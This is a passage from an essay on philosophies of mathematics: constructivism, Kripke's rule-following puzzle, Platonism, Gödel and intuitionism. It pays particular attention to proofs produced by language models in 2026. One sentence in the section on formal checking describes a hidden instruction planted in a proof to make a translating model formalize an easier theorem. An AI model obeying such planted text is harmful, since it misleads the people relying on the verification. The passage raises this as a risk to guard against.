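Social constructivists often cite *Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, which retells the history of a theorem about polyhedra (solids with flat faces) as an argument in an imaginary classroom. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that V − E + F = 2 for a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

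Augustin-Louis Cauchy later gave a proof, which works like this for the cube:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat, as if it were made of rubber. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1, and it is: 8 − 12 + 5.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining squares. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays at 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Taking one away removes either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face. The total stays at 1 either way.
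4. A single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face gives 2.

Corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for a cube but not for every solid, although the argument doesn't seem to depend on the solid being a cube. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

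Lakatos's students give responses modelled on those of real mathematicians. Some say that the hollow cube was never a polyhedron, and write a new definition to exclude it. Others retreat to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The formula always holds for these, but the theorem then leaves out many other solids that obey it. Lakatos favours looking for the step of the proof that fails. With one face removed, neither the hollow cube nor the frame can be stretched flat, so the theorem should be about polyhedra that can. This condition came out of the proof, and nobody would have thought of putting it in a definition beforehand. Mathematicians eventually stopped treating values other than 2 as failures. They now use V − E + F to classify surfaces, and the frame's value of 0 reflects its one hole.

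The history is good evidence that people make mathematical concepts and remake them when proofs go wrong. Euler, for example, was working without the modern concept of a polyhedron, not reasoning imperfectly about it. The history is weaker evidence that people make mathematical truths. The students can choose whether to call the hollow cube a polyhedron, but whatever they choose, its number of corners minus its number of edges plus its number of faces is 4. Lakatos himself thought that people produce mathematics, but that it then develops independently, by laws they do not control.

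### Primes before people

Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics for *Scientific American*, objected to Hersh that when two dinosaurs met two others in a clearing, there were four dinosaurs, though no people were around to agree about it. Similarly, nobody could have arranged seven pebbles in a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column, which is what it means for 7 to be prime. Hersh replied that "four" is an adjective describing the dinosaurs in "four dinosaurs", but a noun naming a number in "four is even". In his view, only the number, as an object of study, is a human creation.

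This accounts for the pebbles, but not for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, since there may not be infinitely many pebbles. If that theorem is about objects people made, was it true before they made them? Cole answers that a practice can create objects that have no beginning. Mathematicians never ask when 7 came into existence, and in Cole's view this way of talking makes it true that 7 has no beginning. Legislatures do something similar when they pass a law that applies to earlier years. But a retroactive law changes how courts treat past events, not the events themselves, whereas Cole needs a practice a few thousand years old to determine what was always true.

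The claim about knowledge also faces a difficulty, because communities make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found an error eleven years later. If knowledge is whatever the community has warranted, mathematicians knew the theorem in 1885 but no longer knew it in 1891. Bloor would accept this, since he uses "knowledge" for whatever people collectively take to be knowledge. That definition is reasonable for a sociologist, but it doesn't answer whether Kempe's readers were right to believe him. Ernest stresses instead that all mathematical knowledge is provisional. One could add that real knowledge is what would survive unlimited criticism, but this reply relies on a standard other than agreement, since Kempe's proof contained the error before anyone had criticized it.

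Critics also say that constructivists mistake the effect for the cause, because mathematicians agree on a result when they see that it is true. When Alpöge posted the Jacobian counterexample, mathematicians gave up the conjecture without negotiating. Courts in two countries can answer the same legal question differently and both be right about their own law, but mathematicians in both countries who compute the determinant of Alpöge's map get −2, and the obvious explanation is that this is its value.

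Bloor would look for the explanation in their education. Everyone able to do the calculation has had years of similar training, and people who multiply polynomials in their own way do not become mathematicians. Standards of proof have also changed. Granville notes that most seventeenth-century mathematicians accepted arguments with infinitely small quantities that their successors replaced. But teachers taught only rules, and the determinant of this particular map, which follows from those rules, surprised nearly everyone. Constructivists need to explain how a rule can have consequences that nobody has yet agreed on.

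### Plus and quus

The deepest argument for social constructivism, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that a rule does not by itself determine what follows from it. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil learning to write down the even numbers. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that this is going on in the same way. The teacher's examples all stopped short of 1,000, so they fit both what the pupil did and what the teacher wanted.

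In a 1982 book, the philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about what anyone means. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, *quus*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, to stay consistent with what you meant before, you should answer 5.

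This is absurd, but it is hard to find a fact that refutes it. Your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. You might say you were following an instruction, such as to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. The sceptic will ask what you meant by "count", a word you have also applied only finitely many times. You could reply that you were always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes when they add long columns of figures, and that doesn't make the mistakes correct. Your dispositions explain what you will answer, but they don't determine what you *ought* to answer, as meaning plus is supposed to do.

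Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person considered alone settles the matter, and looks at the community instead. Teachers say that a child has learned to add when the child's answers agree with other people's often enough. If the child began answering 5, they would correct the child, and if that failed they would stop saying that the child had learned to add. This practice distinguishes being right from merely seeming right to oneself, and a person with nobody to compare answers with would have no such check.

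The argument is awkward for formalists because even the letter-replacing rule in the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 needs someone to apply it to new cases, and further rules about how to apply it would raise the same question. If the argument works, the rules of a formal system have a definite meaning only when people share a practice of applying them.

A community's use of "plus" is finite too. All the additions that everyone has ever done fit some version of quus that departs from plus beyond the largest numbers anyone has used. If finite use can't fix what one person means, it isn't clear how a larger finite amount of use can fix what everybody means. Kripke can reply that he offered agreement only as a description of when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, not as a fact that determines the right answer in advance. This more modest conclusion gives a reason to think that talk of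 correct and incorrect steps needs a practice in which people mostly agree, but no reason to think that 68 + 57 would be 5 if everybody said so. Wittgenstein seems to have held something like the modest view, since he distinguished agreement in opinions from the agreement in ways of acting that makes opinions possible.

### Proofs by language models

Nobody expects a colleague to answer 5, so the puzzle about quus may seem to have no practical importance for people. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, think it is a practical worry about language models. They conclude that a proof from such a model can never give properly *mathematical* justification, however reliable the model becomes.

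They use "mathematical justification" to mean something more than very good evidence. A famous expert's word is good evidence for a theorem, but it isn't a proof. The same is true of a result from the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers to check whether a large number is prime. Primes always pass, and a number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 50 independent rounds is below one in 10³⁰. Few long proofs by people are that reliable, yet mathematicians don't accept the test as a proof of primality, so reliability can't be what distinguishes a proof from very good evidence.

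The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a model has met whatever standard of reliability we like, perhaps by getting every test question right.
2. It learned from a finite amount of text, and its testers have checked a finite number of answers.
3. Any finite set of answers fits many different patterns. A model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it writes 5.
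4. A perfect record therefore cannot rule out that the model's next use of a symbol will differ from a mathematician's.
5. Confidence in its next proof is only a matter of probability, as with the Miller–Rabin test, and falls short of mathematical justification.

The argument doesn't assume that models follow rules or understand anything. A random number generator that happened to print 2, 4, 6, 8 would fit the rule "add 2" without following it, and its next number could be anything.

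Tanswell and Berg accept that a checked proof is a proof whoever wrote it, but they think the hope of checking complicated machine-made proofs is largely illusory. A "centaur" is a person helped by a machine, such as a grandmaster who trains with a chess program. They borrow the term "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow for the opposite arrangement, in which the machine produces the reasoning and a person watches for mistakes. People do this badly, especially when mistakes are rare. Mathematicians reading a colleague's paper often look at the overall strategy and the places where people usually go wrong. A model can go wrong anywhere, even in routine passages where a competent author wouldn't, and its prose is fluent whether or not the mathematics is right. As models improve, the remaining errors become harder to catch because readers stop expecting them.

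A proof assistant can check a tedious proof without losing accuracy. But if the model wrote its proof in ordinary prose, another language model would probably have to formalize it first. If the proof assistant then rejects the result, the translation may be at fault, since there are many more ways to mistranslate a valid proof than to translate it properly. Acceptance is stronger evidence, because a bad translation will seldom pass by luck. It could still pass if the translator made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. A dishonest author might even hide an instruction in the text telling the translator to formalize an easier theorem. To rule all this out, a person would have to inspect the formal proof, which is at least as tiring as inspecting the original.

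### Does the argument prove too much?

Mathematicians also learned from finitely many examples. So if steps 2 to 5 are sound, it seems that human proofs don't give mathematical justification either, and lacking it is not a flaw specific to machine proofs.

Tanswell and Berg reply that they are not sceptics about knowledge in general. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely extend a concept in deviant ways and that teachers can easily correct them when they do. Language models are more like an alien intelligence, and their known behaviour is already strange and unpredictable, so deviance is a serious possibility for them in a way that it is not for people.

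This reply is sensible, but it changes the argument, which now rests on evidence about how models behave. That evidence can improve. Much of what is cited concerns early systems, such as GPT-3.5, which could not reliably multiply large numbers, or models that could prove √2 irrational but failed at √3. If good behaviour over a long period is part of what entitles mathematicians to trust one another, a long enough record should count in a model's favour too. Shared biology might be a reason to expect agreement before there is a record, but it is hard to see why it should matter after that. So unless the argument also applies to people, it can't hold "however reliable" the models become.

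A model's concepts also matter less than they seem to, provided that its proof is on paper. If line 1,389 reads 2 + 2 = 5, a reader can see that it is wrong without a theory of what the model meant. The case against human checking therefore depends entirely on the reverse centaur, which is a claim about attention. That claim is plausible for someone reading hundreds of machine-written papers in a row, but less so for the unit distance disproof, because the nine mathematicians wrote their own version instead of just looking for mistakes in the original.

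The objection to computer checks is strongest when a model translates a prose proof into formal code. The Riemann proof came as Lean code, so there is no translation to check, but people still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra axioms. Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, points out that this takes human reading and agreement, and can be delicate. When three mathematicians formalized one of Scholze's definitions, they had to write thousands of lines of other definitions and theorems before they could state it. But reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the whole proof, and readers can do it once, carefully.

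The only remaining doubt is that the kernel itself might do something like quus. Kripke raised this doubt about machines in general, since a computer is a physical object that can break down, and its past behaviour is finite, like any person's. But in this form the doubt applies equally to a person checking a proof with a pencil. Tanswell and Berg have good reasons for caution about machine-written prose and automatic translation, but they have not shown that reliability could never be enough.

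### A prize for general acceptance

The Clay Mathematics Institute requires community acceptance before it awards the million-dollar prize it offers for solving each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), approved by its directors in 2018, requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, or in one that meets relaxed conditions the Institute has approved. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must achieve "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". As evidence of acceptance, the Institute may consider articles, conferences and awards that discuss or recognize the work.

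Granville thinks these rules leave little doubt that their framers trusted only the community to verify a proof. The rules certainly support the claim about acceptance. They give less support to the claim that knowledge is only acceptance, because general acceptance isn't enough to win. Once a solution is generally accepted, the Institute may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine it again. The rules also cover the case where the Institute cannot decide whether an accepted solution is correct, which would make no sense if acceptance and correctness were the same thing.

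Two announcements in 2026 tested this procedure. In September the Institute responded to an announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the Institute's process was deliberately unhurried. On 4 December, two weeks after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the discovery and formal verification of a proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

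The Institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but maintained that the principles behind them, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold. Acceptance based only on trust in Lean would not meet that description, even if every mathematician shared that trust. The two-year waiting period starts only with a qualifying publication, so nobody can win the Riemann prize before late 2028 unless the Institute changes its rules.

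### Who belongs to the community?

Mathematicians agreed easily, within days, that the Jacobian counterexample was correct, so social constructivists can readily call it knowledge. It is still an awkward example for them, because a few lines of algebra overturned what many experts had expected to be true.

The unit distance disproof fits the constructivist account best, because a few specialists vouched for it and everyone else, including Gowers, relied on them. This is normal for what Ochigame calls highly specialized proofs, which only require that some group of trusted specialists understand each part. The model wrote the first proof, but on this view the community turned it into mathematical knowledge.

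The Riemann proof divides social constructivists from formalists. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted that nobody would care enough about a long formal proof to discuss it, and the rush to compile this one showed that they were wrong. But the people who compiled it were examining the software and the statement, and hardly anyone was discussing the argument, which the social process is supposed to test. In 2023 Ochigame foresaw a standard under which mathematicians would trust the programs that built and checked a proof nobody understands, but left open whether they would adopt it. Lean's maintainers have in effect adopted it, and the Clay Institute has not. A constructivist who says that knowledge is what the community has warranted has to say which community, and the theory gives no way of choosing. It seems fairest to say that the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem for the people who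 trust Lean and is still becoming one for mathematicians at large.

The unread manuscripts are not yet knowledge on any version of social constructivism, and those who think a proof requires acceptance would say they are not yet proofs either. This could change if enough competent readers approved them, even if the text stayed the same. Those readers might not have to be people. OpenAI's model could send its papers to other models, which could criticize them, return them for correction and build on the results.

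Whether that would count depends on whether AI systems can belong to the community. By Kripke's test, a newcomer has mastered addition when its answers agree with everyone else's and it accepts correction when they don't. Current models do this well across much of mathematics. Tanswell and Berg object that solutions to the rule-following puzzle rely on a shared form of life, which models lack, and that models can't write in good faith because they have no intentions. But models learned mathematics from the community's writings, so they have some familiarity with its practices. A better reason for doubt is that members are responsible for what they publish. OpenAI, rather than a model, withdrew the three manuscripts with the sign error, and the Clay rules allow prizes only for persons.

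Constructivists have to leave the question to mathematicians, since constructivism allows no fact outside the practice to settle it. Mathematicians have begun to discuss their response to AI. *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (Plus Maths, 2026) describes a meeting on the subject at the Royal Society in London, with a packed hall and more than 750 people online. Mathematicians could decide to count a model's approval as a referee's report, but constructivists still have to explain why mathematicians could not also decide that the withdrawn manuscripts had the right sign.

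## Platonism: mathematics as facts that exist whether or not anyone finds them

Platonists can easily say why mathematicians couldn't simply decide that the withdrawn manuscripts had the right sign. On their view, the sign is wrong because of facts about mathematical objects, and nobody's decisions affect those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* defines the view by three claims:

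- There are mathematical objects, such as numbers, sets and functions.
- These objects are abstract, meaning that they have no place in space or time and cause nothing.
- They do not depend on intelligent beings, or on what such beings think, say or do.

One can accept the first two claims without the third. Cole, for example, agrees that numbers exist and are abstract, but thinks they exist because of a human practice. Platonism also includes no claim about how people learn about mathematical objects. Older writers often assumed that Platonists believe people can grasp an abstract realm directly, but many modern Platonists don't believe this, which affects what they should say about machines.

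Mathematicians often talk like Platonists while they work, because a problem seems to have an answer before anyone finds it. They may retreat from this view when a philosopher asks where mathematical objects are. Scientific American's *Is the Mathematical World Real?* quotes Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh, who described the typical mathematician as "a Platonist on weekdays and a formalist on Sundays".

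### Arguments for abstract objects

Frege's argument starts from ordinary mathematical sentences. The philosopher John Burgess compares "Eleven is prime" with "Evelyn is prim", which seems to have the same structure. "Evelyn is prim" can be true only if Evelyn exists. If the two sentences work alike, "Eleven is prime" can be true only if eleven exists. The sentence is true, so eleven exists. It is presumably abstract, because mathematicians, unlike zoologists, never ask where the things they study are.

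Formalists such as Landsman and Singh deny that the sentence is true. Other philosophers accept that it is true but think its grammar is misleading. To show that it is, they would need evidence that could persuade a linguist with no stake in the philosophy of mathematics, and such evidence is hard to find.

The argument doesn't show that eleven is independent of people. To support that claim, Platonists can point to how we reason about situations that never happened. An engineer who asks whether a bridge would have survived with thicker girders uses the same arithmetic as for the real bridge. We also use it when we imagine a world without people, so it seems that eleven would have been prime there too, although there would have been no laws or marriages. But this shows only that mathematical truths would have been the same without us. Most Platonists also believe that numbers exist in as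 full a sense as planets do, which this reasoning doesn't establish.

W. V. Quine tried in 1947 to do without abstract objects but later gave up the attempt, and he and Hilary Putnam argued from science instead. They reasoned that physicists can't state their theories without numbers and functions, and that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory requires, so the success of physics is a reason to believe in numbers as well as electrons. This argument needs no special faculty for perceiving numbers, but it supports only the mathematics that scientists use, which the philosopher Hartry Field considers a relatively small part of the subject. Physicists have never needed the Riemann hypothesis to be true, for example. A defender can answer that they do need whole numbers, and that if whole numbers exist, either they all satisfy Lagarias's inequality, which would make the hypothesis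 true, or some number violates it, which would make it false. This answer is less convincing for the very large infinite sets studied mainly by set theorists.

Gödel thought that people have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". One axiom says that for any two things there is a set containing just those two. Anyone who understands what a set is finds this hard to doubt, just as it is hard to doubt that there is a table in front of you. In *Intuitions of Three Kinds in Gödel's Views on the Continuum*, Burgess identifies this experience as Gödel's main reason for believing in a faculty of mathematical intuition. Burgess also asks whether we need such a faculty to explain the experience, since the hunches that mathematicians acquire through practice might feel the same.

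The feeling can also mislead. It seems obvious that for any condition there is a set of all the things that meet it, and Frege's system implied this. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set would be a member of itself exactly when it was not, so Frege's system was inconsistent. Gödel could reply that we also make mistakes about what we see, and that we correct them by looking again.

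### Benacerraf's dilemma

In 1973 Paul Benacerraf argued that philosophers could not meet two reasonable demands at once. The first was that mathematical sentences should work like other sentences, so that "Eleven is prime" is about eleven just as "Evelyn is prim" is about Evelyn. The second, quoted in *What mathematical knowledge could not be*, was that an account of mathematical truth should "mesh with a reasonable epistemology", meaning that it should allow people to know some mathematics. Platonists meet the first demand, but Benacerraf thought that knowing a fact requires some causal connection with the things it concerns. You can know about Evelyn because you have met her or heard from someone who has, but nobody has such a connection with eleven. Formalists easily meet the second demand, because anyone can inspect symbols, but they have to say that theorems don't mean what they appear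 to mean.

*What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (Clarke-Doane 2016) explains why few philosophers still rely on this version. Alvin Goldman proposed the causal theory of knowledge only for empirical knowledge, and philosophers have since abandoned it even there. It doesn't seem to work for general truths. For example, we know that everyone born next century will die, although those people have had no effect on us.

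Field restated the problem without the causal theory. He grants, for the sake of argument, that mathematical objects exist and that mathematicians are nearly always right about them, then asks what explains their success. If someone were always right about today's weather in a distant town, without ever having been there or receiving reports from it, we would expect an explanation. If we became convinced that none was possible, we would stop trusting what that person said next. For eyesight, we can explain how light travels from a table to the eye and how the brain responds. For mathematics, it is hard to see where an explanation would begin, since numbers have no effects. Proofs don't provide one, because they only show that theorems follow from axioms, and Field can ask why we are right about the axioms.

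### Intuition, abundance and safety

Gödel would answer that intuition connects us with sets as sight connects us with tables. But we see a table because light travels from it to our eyes, and Gödel never described anything that plays this role for sets, so the word "intuition" names the connection without explaining it.

Mark Balaguer tries to explain mathematical knowledge without a connection between mathematicians and mathematical objects. On his "full-blooded" Platonism, every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so every consistent theory is true of some objects. Mathematicians therefore can't go wrong as long as they avoid contradictions, and Field agrees that this would explain their success.

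On Balaguer's view, many strange theories are also true of something. By Gödel's second theorem, one of them is arithmetic with the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory describes some objects correctly, but they can't be the numbers people count with. Mathematicians trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis want it to hold for ordinary numbers, so they have to be talking about those. Mark Colyvan and Edward Zalta object that Balaguer's view makes it hard to see how anyone could single out particular objects. Balaguer could reply that our idea of counting singles out the ordinary numbers. We would then have to explain why our axioms fit that idea, but this seems easier than explaining why they fit a realm that never affects us.

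Clarke-Doane questions what Field is asking for. He proposes that information about the source of our beliefs can undermine them only by giving us reason to think they are unsafe or insensitive to the truth. A belief is unsafe if we could easily have ended up with a false one instead. If you learn that a pill gave you random beliefs about history, you should distrust them for this reason. A belief is insensitive if we would have held it even if it were false. If you learn that you always overrate yourself, you should distrust your feeling that an exam went well, because you would feel that way even if it had gone badly.

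Field's challenge seems to give no reason to doubt that our mathematical beliefs are safe or sensitive. Mathematical truths could not have been different, so our beliefs could easily have been false only if we could easily have believed something else. Evolution may have made our basic beliefs about number inevitable, and the rest of mathematics may be the best way to systematize them. If so, our beliefs are safe. They are also trivially sensitive, because 2 + 3 is 5 in every possible situation. Clarke-Doane admits that the evolutionary part is speculative. Natural selection more clearly favours being right about how many lions are nearby than being right about numbers themselves.

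This reply relies heavily on the idea that mathematical truths are necessary. A lucky guess at a theorem is also trivially sensitive, so only safety distinguishes it from a belief with good grounds. Clarke-Doane discusses a machine that labels sentences as logically valid or invalid. Earlier checks found it accurate, so you believe its last five verdicts, all of them "valid". Then you learn that it was stuck on "valid" when it gave them. If the five sentences really are valid, they could not have been invalid, and the stuck machine could not have labelled them differently. You should clearly still stop relying on those verdicts. Clarke-Doane argues that this is because the machine could easily have received an invalid sentence and labelled it valid, so you could easily have formed a false belief of the same kind. He concedes that this explanation needs a principled way to decide which beliefs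 are of the same kind.

### Are machines worse off?

In 1929, Hardy described the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares as a fact to which "Lagrange, and the year 1774, are equally indifferent". Landsman and Singh quote the passage to reject it, but it captures the Platonist's attitude to machine-made mathematics. For a Platonist, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, it has always been true, whether a person or a program finds the proof.

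Platonists can still disagree about whether anyone *knows* it. Some think mathematical knowledge comes from reliable methods. For them, a checked machine proof can provide knowledge if the axioms are true and the checker almost never accepts a faulty proof. As with the stuck machine, it isn't enough that the checker accepted this proof; it must also be disposed to reject faulty ones.

Others think that mathematical knowledge requires rational insight into mathematical objects. If people need insight only into the axioms, someone who sees that Lean's axioms are true could leave the derivation to a computer. If they must also see that each step follows, nobody has the insight required for 17 million lines. Gödel's remark about axioms forcing themselves upon us fits the first requirement better.

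Benacerraf's problem is much the same for a machine as for a person, because numbers have no more effect on computer chips than on brains. Evolution did not shape a language model's beliefs about quantity, but the model learned from what people wrote. If people are reliable about mathematics, learning from their writing helps to explain why the model is too, just as good textbooks help to explain why a student is. The model might still have picked up false beliefs from bad text or faulty training, so its unaided judgement may be less reliable than a person's.

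An engineer can explain, without mentioning abstract objects, why a proof checker's kernel accepts only permitted steps. But the kernel doesn't check whether its axioms are true. People chose those axioms, so Field's question about how they managed to choose true ones still applies.

Machines would lack mathematical knowledge if it required a special faculty that only people have. But nobody has explained how such a faculty would work, so there is little basis for saying that a machine couldn't have it.

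### Gödel's disjunction

In 1951 Gödel argued from his incompleteness theorems that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could settle. He allowed that both might be true.

By "the human mind" he meant an idealized one, with unlimited time and memory and no lapses of attention. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

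1. Suppose that some program prints exactly the statements that the idealized mind can prove.
2. The idealized mind proves only truths, so the program prints only truths and is therefore consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, the program never prints the statement that it is consistent.
4. The idealized mind can't prove that statement either, since the program prints everything the mind can prove. Nor can the mind refute it, because it is true.
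5. So there is a truth that the idealized mind can never establish. Under Gödel's coding, it is a truth about whole numbers.

If no program matches the mind, the first half of the disjunction holds. If some program does, the second half holds.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and the logician William Reinhardt later derived it in a formal system with explicit axioms for proof and truth. Avron (2020) lists six critics of the disjunction, including Koellner, who doubts that the notion of an idealized mind is sound. Such a mind is supposed to know logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and it isn't clear how this relates to human minds.

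Gödel thought that if there were truths about numbers that nobody could ever prove, they would support Platonism. His reason was that creators know everything about what they create. That claim is too strong as it stands, since whoever invented chess didn't know whether White can always win. But in principle someone could work that out from the rules. If nobody could ever prove a truth about numbers, it would be much harder to explain how people had made it true.

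Gödel believed the first half and rejected the second. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), he admitted that he had no convincing argument for either opinion.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could prove the first half. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which it can't prove but which we can see to be true, so no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. If it works, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

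The standard objection is that we can see that the Gödel sentence is true only if we know that the machine is consistent, which can be very hard to establish. Without that knowledge, we can conclude only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too.

Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. If the hypothesis is false, the system is inconsistent, by Hilbert's argument. If the hypothesis is true, all the axioms are true, so no contradiction can follow from them. The system is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody knew whether it was when Koellner wrote this in 2018. People found out in November 2026 with the help of a machine, so this example doesn't suggest that they have a special ability to see that systems are consistent.

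If the machine reasoned exactly as we do, we would have to know that our own reasoning is consistent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) calls our inability to be certain of this a core objection and traces the objection to Alan Turing. Frege's axioms were inconsistent even though he reasoned about them as carefully as anyone.

Penrose concluded more cautiously that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find truths. Koellner accepts this, but mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound. Reinhardt proved that this possibility is consistent with the axioms of his formal system, which seem to include everything Lucas and Penrose assumed. Timothy Carlson later showed that the idealized mind could know that it is some machine, though not which one. Penrose offered a different argument in 1994, which requires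 a theory of truth that applies to statements about truth itself, and Koellner treats it separately.

The logician Sergei Artemov objects to Lucas's argument on different grounds, arguing that formal systems can verify their own consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he accepts that Peano arithmetic can't prove the single sentence "no derivation ends in 0 = 1", but he describes a procedure that takes any particular derivation and constructs a proof, within Peano arithmetic, that it doesn't end that way. The procedure measures how complex the derivation's formulas are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows that every line is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. Artemov holds that this is enough to verify consistency, because it is what Hilbert meant by the term.

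This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Artemov points out, a trivial procedure passes the same formal test. If the derivation ends in 0 = 1, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove whatever is wanted. Otherwise, it inspects the derivation. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring the formal proof to reproduce a genuine informal argument. But then our confidence has to come from the informal argument, which relies on the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true. And Lucas could reply that we can still see the truth of a sentence the machine can't prove.

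The AI results of 2026 don't settle the disjunction, which concerns what minds and machines could do with unlimited time. Given that time, a simple program that listed every derivation in order of length would reach any theorem that a kernel has accepted. Alpöge and Claude's remarkable achievement was to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in practice. Their proof removes the hypothesis from the candidates for an absolutely unsolvable problem, but it can't show that no such problem exists. Gödel thought that the ability to find new axioms distinguishes the mind, and neither the Riemann proof nor the disproofs of the other two conjectures needed any.

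Lucas's argument doesn't fit language models well, because it assumes a consistent machine. Models make mistakes and contradict themselves, as people do, so the statements a model asserts don't form a consistent system to which Gödel's theorem could apply.

### Discoveries, whoever made them

To a Platonist, Alpöge's map already sent three points to the same place in 1939, so Keller's conjecture was false when he made it. Platonists of every kind can agree that people now know it is false, because the calculation is reliable and short enough to satisfy those who want insight.

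The unit distance disproof shows that certain arrangements of points exist, although nobody has drawn them. This doesn't bother Platonists, who think most mathematical objects have never come to anyone's attention. Those who think mathematical knowledge requires insight would say that the specialists who followed the number theory have that insight, and that Gowers knows the result mainly by trusting them.

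Platonists ask more of the Riemann proof than formalists do, because they normally want axioms to be true as well as consistent. This makes little difference here because Hilbert's argument needs only consistency, so even a Platonist who doubts that some of Lean's axioms are true can accept the result. Platonists who care about reliable methods can say that people have known the Riemann hypothesis since November 2026, while those who require insight into every step have to say that it is true but nobody knows it yet.

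Each claim in the unread manuscripts is already true or false, and OpenAI's withdrawal of three papers didn't change which. A theorem can be true even if its proof contains a sign error. Platonists who require insight will say that nobody knows these results until someone understands the proofs. For other Platonists, whether anyone knows them depends on how often the model is right when nobody checks its work, and three withdrawals in a day give only a minimum number of errors. If the model turned out to be almost never wrong, these Platonists might have to say that anyone who believed its correct results in October already knew them, even without a good way to tell that they did.

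## Intuitionism: mathematics as mental construction

Intuitionists deny that every claim in the unread manuscripts is already true or false. L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded the view, thought a statement becomes true only when someone has carried out the mental construction it calls for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luitzen Egbertus Jan Brouwer* quotes his remark that "there are no non-experienced truths". Later intuitionists kept his logic but justified it differently, and they disagree with him about machines.

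### Two ticks of a clock

Brouwer began with the experience of time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* gives the example of hearing a clock tick twice. When the second tick comes, you still remember the first, and you can think of the two together. If you ignore everything particular about the ticks, you are left with the form of one thing and then another. Brouwer identified the number 2 with this form and the number 1 with one of its parts, so he constructed 2 before 1. Adding another unit gives 3, and so on.

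Brouwer called mathematics an "essentially languageless activity of the mind". In his view, symbols help people to remember constructions and to prompt others to repeat them, but a written proof only describes a construction that someone has already carried out in the mind. He thought that Hilbert's search for a consistency proof missed the point, because only a construction can bring a mathematical object into existence, however consistent its description may be.

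### What "or" and "there exists" mean

On this view, you can assert "A or B" only if you can say which one is true. Most mathematicians accept the law of excluded middle, which says that "A or not A" holds for every statement A. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* explains that, for Brouwer, asserting this law amounts to claiming that every mathematical problem has a solution, which nobody has shown.

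Brouwer accepted the law of excluded middle where a finite check can settle whether a statement is true. A calculation will show whether a given whole number satisfies Lagarias's inequality, so we can say in advance that it does or it doesn't. But nobody can check every whole number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008) therefore gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a statement for which "A or not A" did not yet hold, but would once someone proved or refuted the hypothesis.

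Brouwer's student Arend Heyting worked out what the other logical words mean on this view, and the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had similar ideas. Logicians call the result the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov explanation:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a note of which one.
- A proof of "if A, then B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B.
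- A proof of "not A" is a method for turning any proof of A into a contradiction.
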